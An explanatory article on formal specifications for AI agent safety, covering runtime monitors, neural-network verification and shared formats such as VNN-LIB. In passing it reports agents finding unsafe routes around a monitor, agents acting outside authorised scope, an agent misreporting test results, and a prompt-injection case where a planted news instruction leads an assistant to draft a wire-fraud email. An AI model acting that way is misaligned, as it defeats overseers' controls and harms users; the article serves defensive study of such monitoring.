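# Shared Formal Specifications of AI Safety Properties

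## What is a formal safety specification, and what would sharing one involve?

A formal specification states a requirement on a system in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a program can check whether the system meets it. Engineers have long written such specifications for hardware and software whose failure would do serious damage. More recently, researchers have started writing them for AI agents. In an AI agent, a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, chooses and carries out a series of actions such as editing files, sending messages or making payments.

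Most companies and research groups do this work separately. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, complain that every team that deploys an agent builds its own policy language and monitoring, and that most of these reinvent familiar patterns from neighbouring fields. They looked through a range of agent frameworks, policy languages and published training documents but left a systematic survey for later, so their claim is more an informed impression than a measurement. The alternative is a specification library, which is a versioned collection of formal specifications that competing AI developers write and maintain together, with common definitions and a review process. Such a library is still a proposal in AI safety.

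### One rule, in prose and as a formula

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its files under one rule: the agent writes only inside its assigned folders. The same rule as a formula reads

always (if write(p) occurs, then p is in W)

or, in logicians' notation, G (write(p) → p ∈ W).

Here write(p) is the event of the agent writing to the file at location p. Since p stands for any location, the rule covers every write. W is the set of permitted locations, meaning everything inside the assigned folders, and ∈ means "is a member of". The arrow means "if-then", so the rule is satisfied at any step where the agent writes nothing. G is the "always" operator of temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about sequences of events, and it means that whatever follows it must hold at every step. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) uses the same operator to express "f never occurs"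 as G¬f. The folder rule has the same form because it is equivalent to "a write outside W never occurs".

A checker, the program that applies the formula, needs a record of what the agent did. In this example, W contains everything in the folders /reports and /scratch, and we compare two records.

| Step | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read /data/sales.csv | read /data/sales.csv |
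| 2 | write /scratch/totals.txt | write /scratch/totals.txt |
| 3 | write /reports/march.txt | write /payroll/march.txt |

The first record satisfies the formula because both writes land in W and the formula does not restrict reading. The second record violates it at step 3. A program can check both records by comparing locations with a list, without guessing the agent's intentions. An empty record also satisfies the formula, because the formula only forbids writes outside W.

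Specifications for working agents are longer but of the same kind. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) turns the policies of a simulated airline's customer-service desk into formulas over the agent's tool calls, which are the requests an agent makes to outside software. One policy is that before the agent cancels a reservation, it must check whether any of the flights has already flown. The formula requires that for every cancellation call c there is an earlier call c′ to the tool that checks flown status, where c′ concerns the same reservation and returned the answer that no flight has flown. A checker for this rule has to look back over the record of calls, whereas a checker for the folder rule needs only the current step.

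### Two senses of "safety"

The folder rule is a safety property in a technical sense that predates LLMs by decades. Leslie Lamport introduced the idea in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave it the form used below. Informally, a safety property rules out some "bad thing". Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ that violates P does so at some identifiable step i, after which nothing can repair the damage:

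if σ violates P, then there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ violates P

where σᵢ means the first i steps of σ. A violation therefore always shows in a finite record. In the second record above, the agent could delete /payroll/march.txt at step 4 and the record would still break the rule, since the write has happened.

Liveness properties, by contrast, require that a "good thing" eventually happen. "The agent eventually deletes its scratch files" is a liveness property. The deletion may still come however long the record grows, so, as *Reactive Safety* (2011) points out, a finite record can never show that a liveness property has failed. Adding a deadline can turn such a requirement into a safety property. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of access to a resource. Requiring that nobody be locked out forever is not a safety property, but requiring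 that nobody wait longer than a fixed maximum is. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In principle, then, a specification writer can split any such requirement into a part whose violations show up in finite records and a part whose violations never do.

The everyday meaning of "AI safety" is much broader and looser than the technical one. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, sorts the participants' definitions into three groups. The first concerns the state of the system (a car never exceeds the speed limit), the second concerns resistance to attackers, and the third concerns the people who deal with the system, who may reasonably distrust a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. The technical and everyday senses overlap only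 partly. A ban on file names containing the letter q is a safety property in the technical sense, even though it protects nobody. "The model does not manipulate its users" is an important requirement in the everyday sense, but it does not specify an event that a checker could obviously look for. This difficulty is one of several limits on what developers can formalise.

### Three uses of one specification

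A developer can use a formal specification to prove properties of a system before deployment, monitor the system while it runs, or generate tests, and each use provides a different kind of assurance.

Proof covers the most cases. In model checking, as *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes it, a program checks whether the formula holds on all possible executions of a model of the system. The result is only as reliable as the model, and current methods cannot prove such properties for a frontier LLM's behaviour as a whole. Developers can still prove properties of the ordinary software around it. If all of an agent's file operations pass through one small gateway program, a developer could prove that the gateway never forwards a write outside W. That guarantee holds whatever the LLM attempts, as long as it cannot bypass the gateway.

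He and colleagues apply proof to the agent's plan. Their agent must first write its plan in a small programming language, and an automated verifier called Dafny then checks every path through it. In their example, the plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the past 24 hours. Dafny rejects this plan before the agent calls any tools, because no step checks whether a flight has already flown. An LLM may still depart from a proven plan once it starts acting, so the system also includes a runtime monitor, which inspects actions as they happen and can block or report violations.

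A monitor checks only the run it is observing. Bollig gives it three possible verdicts: true, false, and a question mark for "not yet known". It cannot return "true" for the folder rule while the agent is still able to write somewhere it shouldn't, so months of clean logs show only that no violation has occurred so far. Blocking noncompliant tool calls gives a stronger result. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) gives the argument: if the record complies now, and the system releases a tool call only when the record would still comply with that call added, then the record complies after every step. Schneider proved that a mechanism that watches a run and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. These include access-control rules such as the folder rule.

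On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, He and colleagues report that their agents complied with the specifications every time, compared with at most 93% for the alternatives they tried. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, since the monitor blocks the same violations that the score counts. The agents also completed tasks at 1.7 times the average rate of the best alternatives, which was harder to achieve because blocking alone can leave few tasks done properly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single experiment, and the reviewers call for replication, but it suggests that a monitor can block most unsafe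 actions without making the task as a whole safe or successful.

To design tests, a developer works backwards from the violation. A write with p outside W breaks the folder rule, so the developer sets up situations that might lead to one, such as an assigned folder containing a shortcut to the payroll folder, a request that mentions a file in a neighbouring folder, or a document with a planted instruction to save a copy elsewhere. The developer then uses the formula to check whether each run broke the rule. *Science of Safe AI* lists the labour of labelling test data and the lack of adequate coverage measures among the weaknesses of testing. A formula helps more with labelling than with coverage. A single failed test is enough to show that the system can break the rule, but passed tests are evidence only about the situations tested.

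Kumar and Jha want to use a single specification for enforcement, evaluation and deciding when to call in a human. They are building a prototype, CARMA, for agents that load data into company databases. So far they have reported its design and progress but no measurements.

### Meeting a specification and having the right one

Suppose the agent deletes a file in the payroll folder. The current formula does not count deletion as a write, so the record passes even though the company has lost its file. Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from validation, which shows that the specification captures what people need. Here verification succeeded, but validation had already failed when somebody chose which events the formula would cover. The checker cannot catch this error because it tests the record only against the formula.

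Validation therefore takes people who understand the purpose of the rule. He and colleagues had an LLM draft their formulas, then checked the airline's policy by hand, clause by clause, to confirm that at least one formula covered every rule about changing data that a monitor could enforce from tool calls. This manual check was needed because LLM translations can lose the intended meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept it. Newer models may well do better, but a person would still have to check their translations.

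A second distinction is between machine-readable and machine-checkable rules. A rule is machine-checkable if a program can decide from a system or a record of its actions whether the requirement holds. Suppose a company published its folder rule as a data file with the entries "topic: file access", "scope: assigned folders only" and "severity: high". The file would be machine-readable, because software could parse it, sort it by severity and display it. But no program could decide from it whether the second record above complies, because the file does not identify the assigned folders or define writing. Adding a list for W, a definition of write(p) and the formula would make the rule machine-checkable.

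### Other documents that look similar

AI companies publish guidelines on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Companies use such texts to train models and to judge their replies, but both documents are prose, not formal specifications. Kumar and Jha object that two teams cannot combine their constitutions, that the same word can mean different things in each, and that training leaves nothing separate from the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) for anyone to version or audit. The last point is slightly overstated, since the companies do publish and revise the texts. The main gap is that no program can decide, from the text's exact meaning, whether a given reply complies. Developers do use LLMs as guardrails to grade replies, but He and colleagues note that such judgements are probabilistic and carry no formal guarantee.

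A safety framework is another kind of document, in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it will test for, at what capability level it will add safeguards, and who makes that decision. Most of its requirements apply to people and committees.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method that produces a rate. For example, Dantas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% across 2,000 safety test cases. A specification contains no tasks, and checking a run against it gives "yes", "no" or "not yet". The two combine well, as in the airline work, which took its tasks from a benchmark and used formulas to judge the runs.

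### What developers would share

If two rival developers adopted the folder rule together, they would need to share four things and keep a fifth separate:

- Definitions. Both must mean the same by write(p): whether it includes deleting and renaming, and whether p is the location the agent named or the one the computer reaches after following a shortcut. Kumar and Jha call this conformity, and without it a common formula is common only on paper.
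- Text. This is the formula with its definitions and its threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker or a misbehaving agent can do, all under a version number.
- Review, by people at both companies and preferably outside them, who look for cases like the deleted payroll file.
- Maintenance. Agents acquire new tools, and somebody needs the authority to accept, change or withdraw an entry. That person is a maintainer.
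- Evidence, which each developer produces for its own system. Conformance means that a system meets a named version of a specification, with evidence that others can inspect.

Much stays private under such an arrangement, including each developer's model. Each developer fills in its own W, so the same formula may let one agent write to report folders and the other to a code repository. Each also writes its own event mapping, which translates its agent's logs and tool calls into the events used in the specification. The mappings are separate because one agent may save files through a dedicated tool while the other types commands into a terminal.

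Developers can share a formula more easily than a proof. A proof that the first developer's gateway never forwards a forbidden write applies to that gateway's code, and it establishes nothing about the second developer's code, even if both use the same formula. If both ran the same open-source gateway, the proof could carry over, though each developer would still have to show that its agent had no other way to reach the files. Developers can also share test situations with the specification, but test results describe one agent at one date. Two developers could therefore both claim to conform to the same version of the folder rule, one based on a proof and the other on six months of monitoring logs that show no violations, and a customer comparing them would need to know which evidence each had.

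## Which AI safety properties can a machine check?

The folder rule is easy to formalise because a file location is exact. Many AI safety requirements refer to less definite things. How much of a requirement a machine can check depends mainly on whether the requirement refers to the software around a model, the numbers that enter and leave a neural network, the meaning of a reply, or events in the outside world. Checking gets harder in roughly that order.

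### Limits on the software around a model

An LLM on its own only produces text. Separate software turns the text into tool calls, and since developers write that software, they can state exactly which calls it should pass on. A rule about permissions has the same form as the folder rule, with a set of permitted tools in place of W, and policy languages such as Amazon's Cedar can already express it. A spending limit adds some arithmetic:

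always (the agent's payments so far today add up to at most B)

The checker keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would push it above B.

Rules about which systems an agent can reach are a little harder, because one machine can pass requests on to another. Suppose an agent may contact only an internal search server, but the search server can contact the payroll server. A check of the agent's own connections finds nothing wrong, yet the agent may be able to reach the payroll server in two steps. The specification therefore has to cover the whole network:

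no chain of permitted connections leads from the agent to a machine in F

where F is the set of forbidden machines. A program can decide this by following every permitted connection outwards from the agent until it finds no new machines. The result applies to the network configuration that the program read, so an out-of-date configuration file yields a correct answer about a network that no longer exists.

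Information flow is the hardest of these limits to check. Suppose an agent reads a salary file and also writes a public newsletter, and no salary information should end up in the newsletter. Blocking exact copies is not enough, since "the director earns more than the mayor" copies no figure. Computer scientists define the requirement by comparing two runs:

for all runs σ and σ′, if they have the same public inputs and the same random choices, then they have the same public outputs

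Suppose an agent with access to a salary file writes a company newsletter. Noninterference requires that changing only the salaries leaves the newsletter unchanged. This is not a safety property in the technical sense, because it concerns pairs of runs and a monitor observes only one. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule by labelling the salary data as secret, passing the label on to everything computed from that data, and keeping labelled material out of the newsletter. This rule quickly becomes too strict for an LLM, because any of its output may depend on anything it has read. Once the model reads the salary file, all of its later output carries the label, and the agent can no longer write the newsletter. The developer has to split the work so that the model writing the newsletter never receives salary data.

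*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) explicitly separates the LLM, whose output is probabilistic, from the ordinary computations around it, so that properties of those computations can be proved in advance. Only those computations come with certificates, which the proof checker Lean 4 examines. A certificate counts only if Lean accepts it, it has no unfinished steps, and it relies on no axioms beyond three standard ones.

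Security specialists seem to want more of this work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. The paper discloses that one co-author helped found a company whose products fit both recommendations, though the ranking came from the people consulted. In 2026, agents from several laboratories acted outside their authorised scope, which concerns their permissions and the systems they can reach.

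Even perfectly enforced permissions can't prevent all harm, because a permitted action can be harmful. An agent allowed to email customers can send them false information, and no list of permitted tools or recipients will prevent that.

### Input-output properties of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function, so one can also state exact properties of the network itself. Researchers have studied one above all, local robustness. A network that recognises a stop sign in a photograph should still recognise it after a tiny change to the pixels. For a particular input x and a distance ε, the network is locally robust at x if

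for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then class(x′) = class(x)

where class(x) is the category the network predicts and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Depending on the study, that distance may be the largest change to any one pixel value or the straight-line distance over all of them. There are far too many possible x′ to test one by one.

A verifier covers all allowed inputs at once by starting with their range and calculating, layer by layer, a range certain to contain every possible output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how such ranges can become too wide. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Because x₂ cancels out, z equals 2x₁ and its true range is −2 to 2.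 The method that needs the least computation treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated numbers between −2 and 2, and so puts z between −4 and 4. A more precise method called CROWN writes each bound in terms of the original inputs, which preserves the cancellation.

Suppose the goal is to prove that z never exceeds 3. (In a robustness proof, z would be a rival class's score minus the correct class's score, and the goal would be to prove that it stays below 0.) The quick method gives an upper limit of 4, which neither proves nor disproves the claim. The verifier can then divide the inputs into four quarters, according to the signs of x₁ and x₂, and repeat the same crude calculation on each. The upper limits are now 3, 3, 1 and 1. Since none exceeds 3 and the quarters cover every allowed input, the proof is complete.

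The technique is called branch and bound, and it can be very slow. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A verifier may have to consider both cases for each unit whose input could be positive or negative, and n such units give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Deciding robustness for these networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. A verifier therefore either finds a proof or a counterexample, or reaches its time limit without an answer.

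The main benchmark for these tools is VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which teams run their verifiers on the same problems, written in a shared format called VNN-LIB. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the largest network included was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Its inclusion does not mean that anyone proved it robust. The winning tool settled 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples, but VGG16 was in a separate track. Transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, were much smaller. The two dedicated vision transformers had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because the proposers had simplified them to make verification more feasible.

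Much larger networks can be certified if their designers build them for it from the start. Suppose a network chooses between two classes by the sign of a score, and moving the input a distance d never changes the score by more than K × d. If K is 1 and the score at x is 0.8, no change to x smaller than 0.8 can flip the sign. Multiplying the bounds of a deep network's layers gives a bound on K, but with ordinary layers the product tends to be too large to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers that keep distances from growing, so that the whole network has K = 1, and trains models with up to 2 billion parameters, the largest certified among these recent results.

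Certification reduces its accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the 2-billion-parameter model classified 57.0% of images correctly, while ordinary classifiers exceed 80%. It was both correct and provably robust on 41.2% of images for ε = 36/255. For a version trained for ε = 1, the two figures were 41.0% and 22.4%. The distances are also small. Spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 36/255 alters each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step.

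Verification is less advanced for existing language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with pretrained transformers at the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, models several generations old, and certifies that findings about their inner workings on one input also hold for nearby inputs. Memory is part of the obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, in addition to the memory needed for the verifier's bounds. Splitting the whole calculation across two graphics processors halved peak memory, but on a six-layer network it loosened the bounds by almost 800, making them useless. Splitting only the storage of the weights saved 34–39% of memory and left the bounds unchanged.

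Another reason for caution is that a small distance in pixel values, though convenient, is often a poor stand-in for the changes that matter in practice. *Science of Safe AI* contrasts it with rain, fog and deliberate alterations to a scene, which can change many pixels a great deal. For text, it is unclear what a small distance means. One VNN-COMP benchmark turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers and draws a box around the paraphrases of a sentence. The verifier must then show that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

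Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. The organisers of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that broke a property on one type of hardware and not on another. For the next round, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, fixed the reference software and stopped accepting inputs that lay slightly outside the specified range. A counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts against a rival tool that reports a proof. These rules make the verdicts reproducible, but they do not guarantee that a deployed network on other hardware behaves like the network in the proof when an input is very close to the boundary.

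### Behaviour described in human concepts

A rule against deception looks at first like the folder rule:

always (if reply(r) occurs, then not deceptive(r))

The formula's logic is fine, but it lacks a definition of deceptive(r) that a program could apply. Defining it as "contains a false statement" would count honest mistakes and every piece of fiction as deceptive, yet miss an agent that truthfully reports "I ran the tests" and leaves out that they all failed. Requiring also that the model believes the statement is false and intends the user to accept it is closer to what people mean by deception. But nobody has the exact definitions of belief and intention, in terms of a network's numbers, that the formula would then need.

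No test of a reply alone can determine exactly whether it helps someone make a weapon, because that depends on the reader and on the other replies the reader has received. The same paragraph about a toxin may tell a pharmacist nothing new but give someone else the missing step. A user can also spread a dangerous question over several conversations that each look innocent.

Developers get around this by training a classifier, a second model that labels replies as acceptable or not. Call it C. The formula becomes

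always (if reply(r) occurs, then C(r) = acceptable)

and a machine can check that. But the guarantee is now about C's labels. Suppose a monitor blocks everything that C flags, and C misses 1% of harmful replies. If the model produces 10,000 harmful replies, about 100 of them reach users, and the monitor's log shows no violation of the formula.

The most ambitious work on LLM outputs makes the same substitution. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt passes a test. Its program builds a tree of possible replies, one word fragment at a time, always extending the most probable unfinished branch. If at any point complete replies with a total probability of 0.6 have passed and replies with a total of 0.1 have failed, the true probability lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and further work narrows the gap. In tests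 for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the program identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) derives only a lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply, so its method can show that a prompt is unsafe but not that it is safe.

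These are real guarantees about large language models, which many researchers had considered out of reach. They hold for one prompt at a time, and Wadhwa and colleagues are clear that they are relative to the chosen test, since harmfulness has no complete formal specification. A short calculation gives the price of the substitution. Let h be the true probability of a harmful reply and m the share of harmful replies that C misses. C then flags replies with a total probability of at least (1 − m)h. If the verifier proves that C flags at most δ, it follows that

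h ≤ δ / (1 − m)

With δ = 0.001 and m = 0.05, h is at most about 0.00105, barely above δ. With m = 0.99, the limit on h rises to 0.1, or one reply in ten. The proof establishes δ but not m, which developers can only estimate from examples, so m is the weakest number in the guarantee. It is also the most likely to get worse after it is measured, because attackers look for prompts on which m is high, and training a model to satisfy C can push the model towards harmful replies that C misses.

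Developers can sometimes make parts of a vague concept, such as deception, exact. For example, a developer could require that an agent never report "all tests passed" unless the log contains an earlier test run in which they did. This rule covers one narrow form of deception, and a monitor can check it without a classifier as long as the agent reports the result in a structured field rather than free text. A library could collect many such rules, but publishing them under the title "no deception" would be misleading.

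### Effects on the world

Some requirements concern what happens after the system has acted, for example that a drone does not hit anyone or that a chemical plant does not explode. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a general scheme for such cases in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
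- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a probability. With M for the world model and S for the set of acceptable outcomes, it could read

in M, the probability that the system's actions lead to an outcome outside S is at most δ

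Small examples that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier already exist. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains nine control tasks, each with two to six variables such as position and speed. The equations of motion are the world model. The specification requires that a system starting in a safe region stay there, and the verifier has to show this for every state within set bounds.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the scheme will not extend to the dangers people most fear from AI. He points out that a proof applies to a model of the world, so it can be no better than that model and the measurements fed into it. The most serious threats involve living bodies and human behaviour, which nobody can model in nearly enough detail for a strong proof. He doubts that more capable AI will solve this soon, because much of what is missing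 is data. People can also alter physical devices, so a guarantee about a device would require continual inspection.

Proponents replied that if a system has a safety property, then a proof of it exists, by Gödel's completeness theorem, and that making the proof explicit is worth the effort. They said critics had reversed this claim by reading it as a promise that formal methods can guarantee any desired safety property. They add that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, and that writing down the safety criteria engineers have today and checking designs against them would already help a great deal.

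The appeal to Gödel is weak. His completeness theorem shows that whatever follows logically from a set of axioms can be proved from them. For a physical system, somebody first has to supply axioms that describe it correctly, and Dickson doubts that this can be done. The argument fails even for some software. Imagine a program that searches through every proof from a given set of axioms and writes outside W only if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never breaks the folder rule, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove this. The example matters little in practice, because nobody would build a file gateway that way, but it shows that a program can be safe without being provably safe.

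The point about accidental safety is better, and Hu and colleagues' networks are some evidence for it. Certification worked on networks with billions of parameters when the designers planned for it, but this made the networks considerably less accurate.

Dickson's first objection is correct. In one benchmark, for example, the proposers replaced the motion of a small drone with a neural network trained to imitate it, because that suits the verifiers better. A proof would then apply to the imitation and would not cover its differences from a real drone. But the objection would also count against much of ordinary engineering, where models are never exact. Engineers cope by using cautious limits. A proof that covers every wind up to 20 metres per second does not depend on a prediction of the wind, only on the maximum being right. This works where people know such limits from long measurement.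 Dickson's objection still holds for persuasive messages, because nobody knows a comparable limit on how a population will respond to them.

A DNA synthesis machine illustrates both sides of the dispute. The rule "The machine never produces a sequence on list L" can be checked today, and it is the kind of existing criterion that proponents want to encode. Checking "The machine never produces anything that could start an epidemic" requires a model of human biology and of how people mix. A shared library could include the first rule and leave biologists to maintain L, but there is no way yet to state the second rule in it.

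The table sets out the properties with what each check leaves to trust.

| Property | Formal statement | Checker | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and spending | always (if the agent calls t, then t ∈ T); always (payments today ≤ B) | Runtime monitor, or proof checker applied to the gateway | Every action passes through the gateway, and the event mapping is correct |
| Reachable systems | No chain of permitted connections leads from the agent to F | Model checker run on the network configuration | The configuration matches the real network |
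| Information flow | Same public inputs and random choices give the same public outputs | Proof checker, or a runtime monitor that enforces a stricter rule with labels | Labels follow the data, and no hidden channel exists |
| Local robustness | For every x′ within ε of x, class(x′) = class(x) | Neural-network verifier | Real changes to the input stay within ε, and rounding does not alter the result |
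| Deception, help with weapons | always (if reply(r) occurs, then C(r) = acceptable) | Runtime monitor using C, or a verifier such as BEAVER for one prompt | C rarely misses harmful replies, even under attack |
| Effects on the world | In M, the probability of an outcome outside S is at most δ | Proof checker, or neural-network verifier for small control tasks | M describes the world well enough, and S excludes the harms that matter |

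## What specifications do AI developers already share?

Parts of a shared library already exist, but none of them is a formal safety library that leading AI developers maintain together. Researchers who build neural-network verifiers share formal specifications in a standard format. Software companies can write their permissions in a common, formally defined language. AI developers publish safety policies that cover many of the same topics, but each developer writes its policy in its own prose.

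### The "missing layer"

Kumar and Jha divide the oversight of an AI agent into five layers: making its actions visible, specifying what it may do, controlling its access to tools, evaluating it, and calling in a human when something goes wrong. They call the specification layer missing. They accept that many people work on it, but argue that the work has not become an engineering discipline. They looked for four signs of maturity:

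- a shared vocabulary, so that two teams call the same kind of rule by the same name
- design principles that tell an author what a good specification looks like
- composability standards, so that one team can combine its rules with another's and detect conflicts
- governance practices, such as version histories, sign-off and a procedure for retiring old rules.

They see all four signs in software engineering, database design and cryptography, and none in AI specification. They considered systems including agent frameworks such as LangChain and OpenAI's AgentKit, the policy languages Cedar and Rego, public documents on how companies train their models to behave, case studies of formal methods, and system cards, which are developers' published reports on their models. They leave a structured survey, with published criteria for classifying each system, to a companion paper, and say that similar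 work may exist outside the set they looked at.

This is reasonable evidence only about public practice. Kumar and Jha chose the systems themselves and published no scoring criteria, so nobody can repeat their scoring. They say that companies typically specify an agent's limits in system prompts (standing instructions in ordinary language) that engineers edit ad hoc, but outsiders can't easily check what companies do internally. The score of "none" for governance is also hard to reconcile with their presenting Cedar's versioning and governance as a model. A more defensible conclusion is that good practice exists for permissions but has not spread to rules about a model's output.

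Kumar and Jha's opening example suggests one reason. An assistant at a financial firm reads a news item with a planted instruction and drafts an email recommending that a client wire money to the attacker. Kumar and Jha propose a rule they consider enforceable, that news may inform a summary but may not produce content recommending an action. Whether a sentence recommends an action depends on its meaning, so a checker would need a classifier, with all the weaknesses of a classifier for harmful replies. A cruder rule, that no bank account number from a news item may appear in an email, would have stopped this attack without a classifier. Kumar and Jha call the missing layer a coordination gap, not a research gap. That seems right for the crude rule, but nobody yet has an exact definition of the general rule to coordinate on.

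### A common format for neural networks

Neural-network verification comes closest to having a shared formal library. Competing verifiers all read specifications in the VNN-LIB format, and the organisers of the yearly competition, VNN-COMP, publish every specification it uses.

A VNN-LIB file describes a violation and asks the verifier to look for one. Take the small network from the earlier example, with two inputs between −1 and 1 and an output that should never exceed 3. In version 1.0 of the format, the file would read

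```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (> Y0 3.0))
```

X0 and X1 are the inputs, Y0 is the output, and each comparison sign comes before the two things it compares. An input that satisfies all three lines is a counterexample, and the property holds if the verifier proves that no such input exists.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. People writing a specification had no way to state whether its numbers were exact or rounded as computers round them. The problem a file posed also had no mathematical definition, so nobody could prove that a verifier had solved the right one.

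The format also allowed only one network, with one list or grid of input numbers and one of output numbers, and a narrow range of formulas. Researchers got around these restrictions by altering the networks. Kaulen and colleagues describe a power-grid benchmark whose proposers built the calculation of electrical limits into the network because VNN-LIB had no trigonometric functions. Roy and colleagues object to the similar practice of merging several networks before verification, because nobody deploys the merged network.

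Two Master's students at the University of Western Australia, Ann Roy and Allen Antony, drafted version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard with help from the original VNN-LIB team in Italy. Their supervisor asked a mailing list for comments in July 2025 (Daggitt, 2025, *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*), and the group released the standard that December. It has a grammar, number types and an exact mathematical meaning for each query, and a single file can now refer to several networks. The group also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs, to make sure it was consistent.

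A VNN-LIB 2.0 file gives the types and shapes of a network's inputs and outputs but does not name a particular network. Roy and colleagues did this so that researchers would not have to rewrite a specification whenever somebody exported the network again. Two developers could also apply one file to their own networks, as long as the inputs mean the same thing in both. The format cannot guarantee this, because the first input might be speed in one network and altitude in the other, and the verifier would accept both.

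VNN-LIB 2.0 still depends on ONNX, the format in which researchers store networks, and ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write a semantics for part of ONNX, but as of 2026 it had announced no release date. Roy and colleagues therefore list what VNN-LIB needs from any network format, such as its number types and the function that each network computes, and define everything else in terms of that list. This is a sensible approach because they don't have to wait for the ONNX semantics or release a new version of VNN-LIB whenever ONNX changes. But the meaning of a query about a particular stored network is still only as exact as the account of ONNX used to interpret it.

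Researchers adopted the new version quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that at the July 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the main track came in version 2.0, and four of the six in the extended track came only in that version. The verifiers could read most of these files and used version 1.0 for the rest. Ready-made parsers, the programs that read such files, probably helped. In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) offered free parsers and said they ran 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers.

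Thirteen verifiers took part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came a close second with 2,279 points. Two people at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Writing a new verifier is apparently no longer a large project when there is a shared format and thousands of public test problems. Shared files also make errors easier to find, because the organisers can compare different verifiers' answers to the same problem. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

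Some shared specifications concern safety in the ordinary engineering sense. One benchmark has ten properties for 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Another, from Collins Aerospace, covers networks that predict how long a mechanical part will last. Its specifications require that small sensor errors not change the prediction much, that the prediction move in the right direction as the readings shift, and that it stay within an expected range under given conditions.

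safeNLP, the benchmark closest to chatbots, draws boxes around the paraphrases of a sentence. Its sentences come from a collection of questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and a collection of medical queries. Its proposal cites an EU requirement that chatbots disclose what they are. A proof can show that the classifier recognizes when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, but it does not show whether the chatbot then answers truthfully.

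None of the leading AI developers entered a verifier in VNN-COMP in 2026. Nearly all the teams came from universities or public research institutes, and two companies, Safe Intelligence and MathWorks, helped pay for the computing. Anyone can propose a benchmark, and the teams that enter verifiers vote on which benchmarks to include in the main track. The competition shows that rivals can share formal specifications for years. But these rivals compete over verifiers, so they have an obvious reason to want common benchmarks, and companies that compete over AI models may not.

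### A common language for permissions

Cedar, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed, is a language for stating who may do what to which resource. Part of the folder rule could read

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"analyst",
  action == Action::"write",
  resource in Folder::"reports"
);
```

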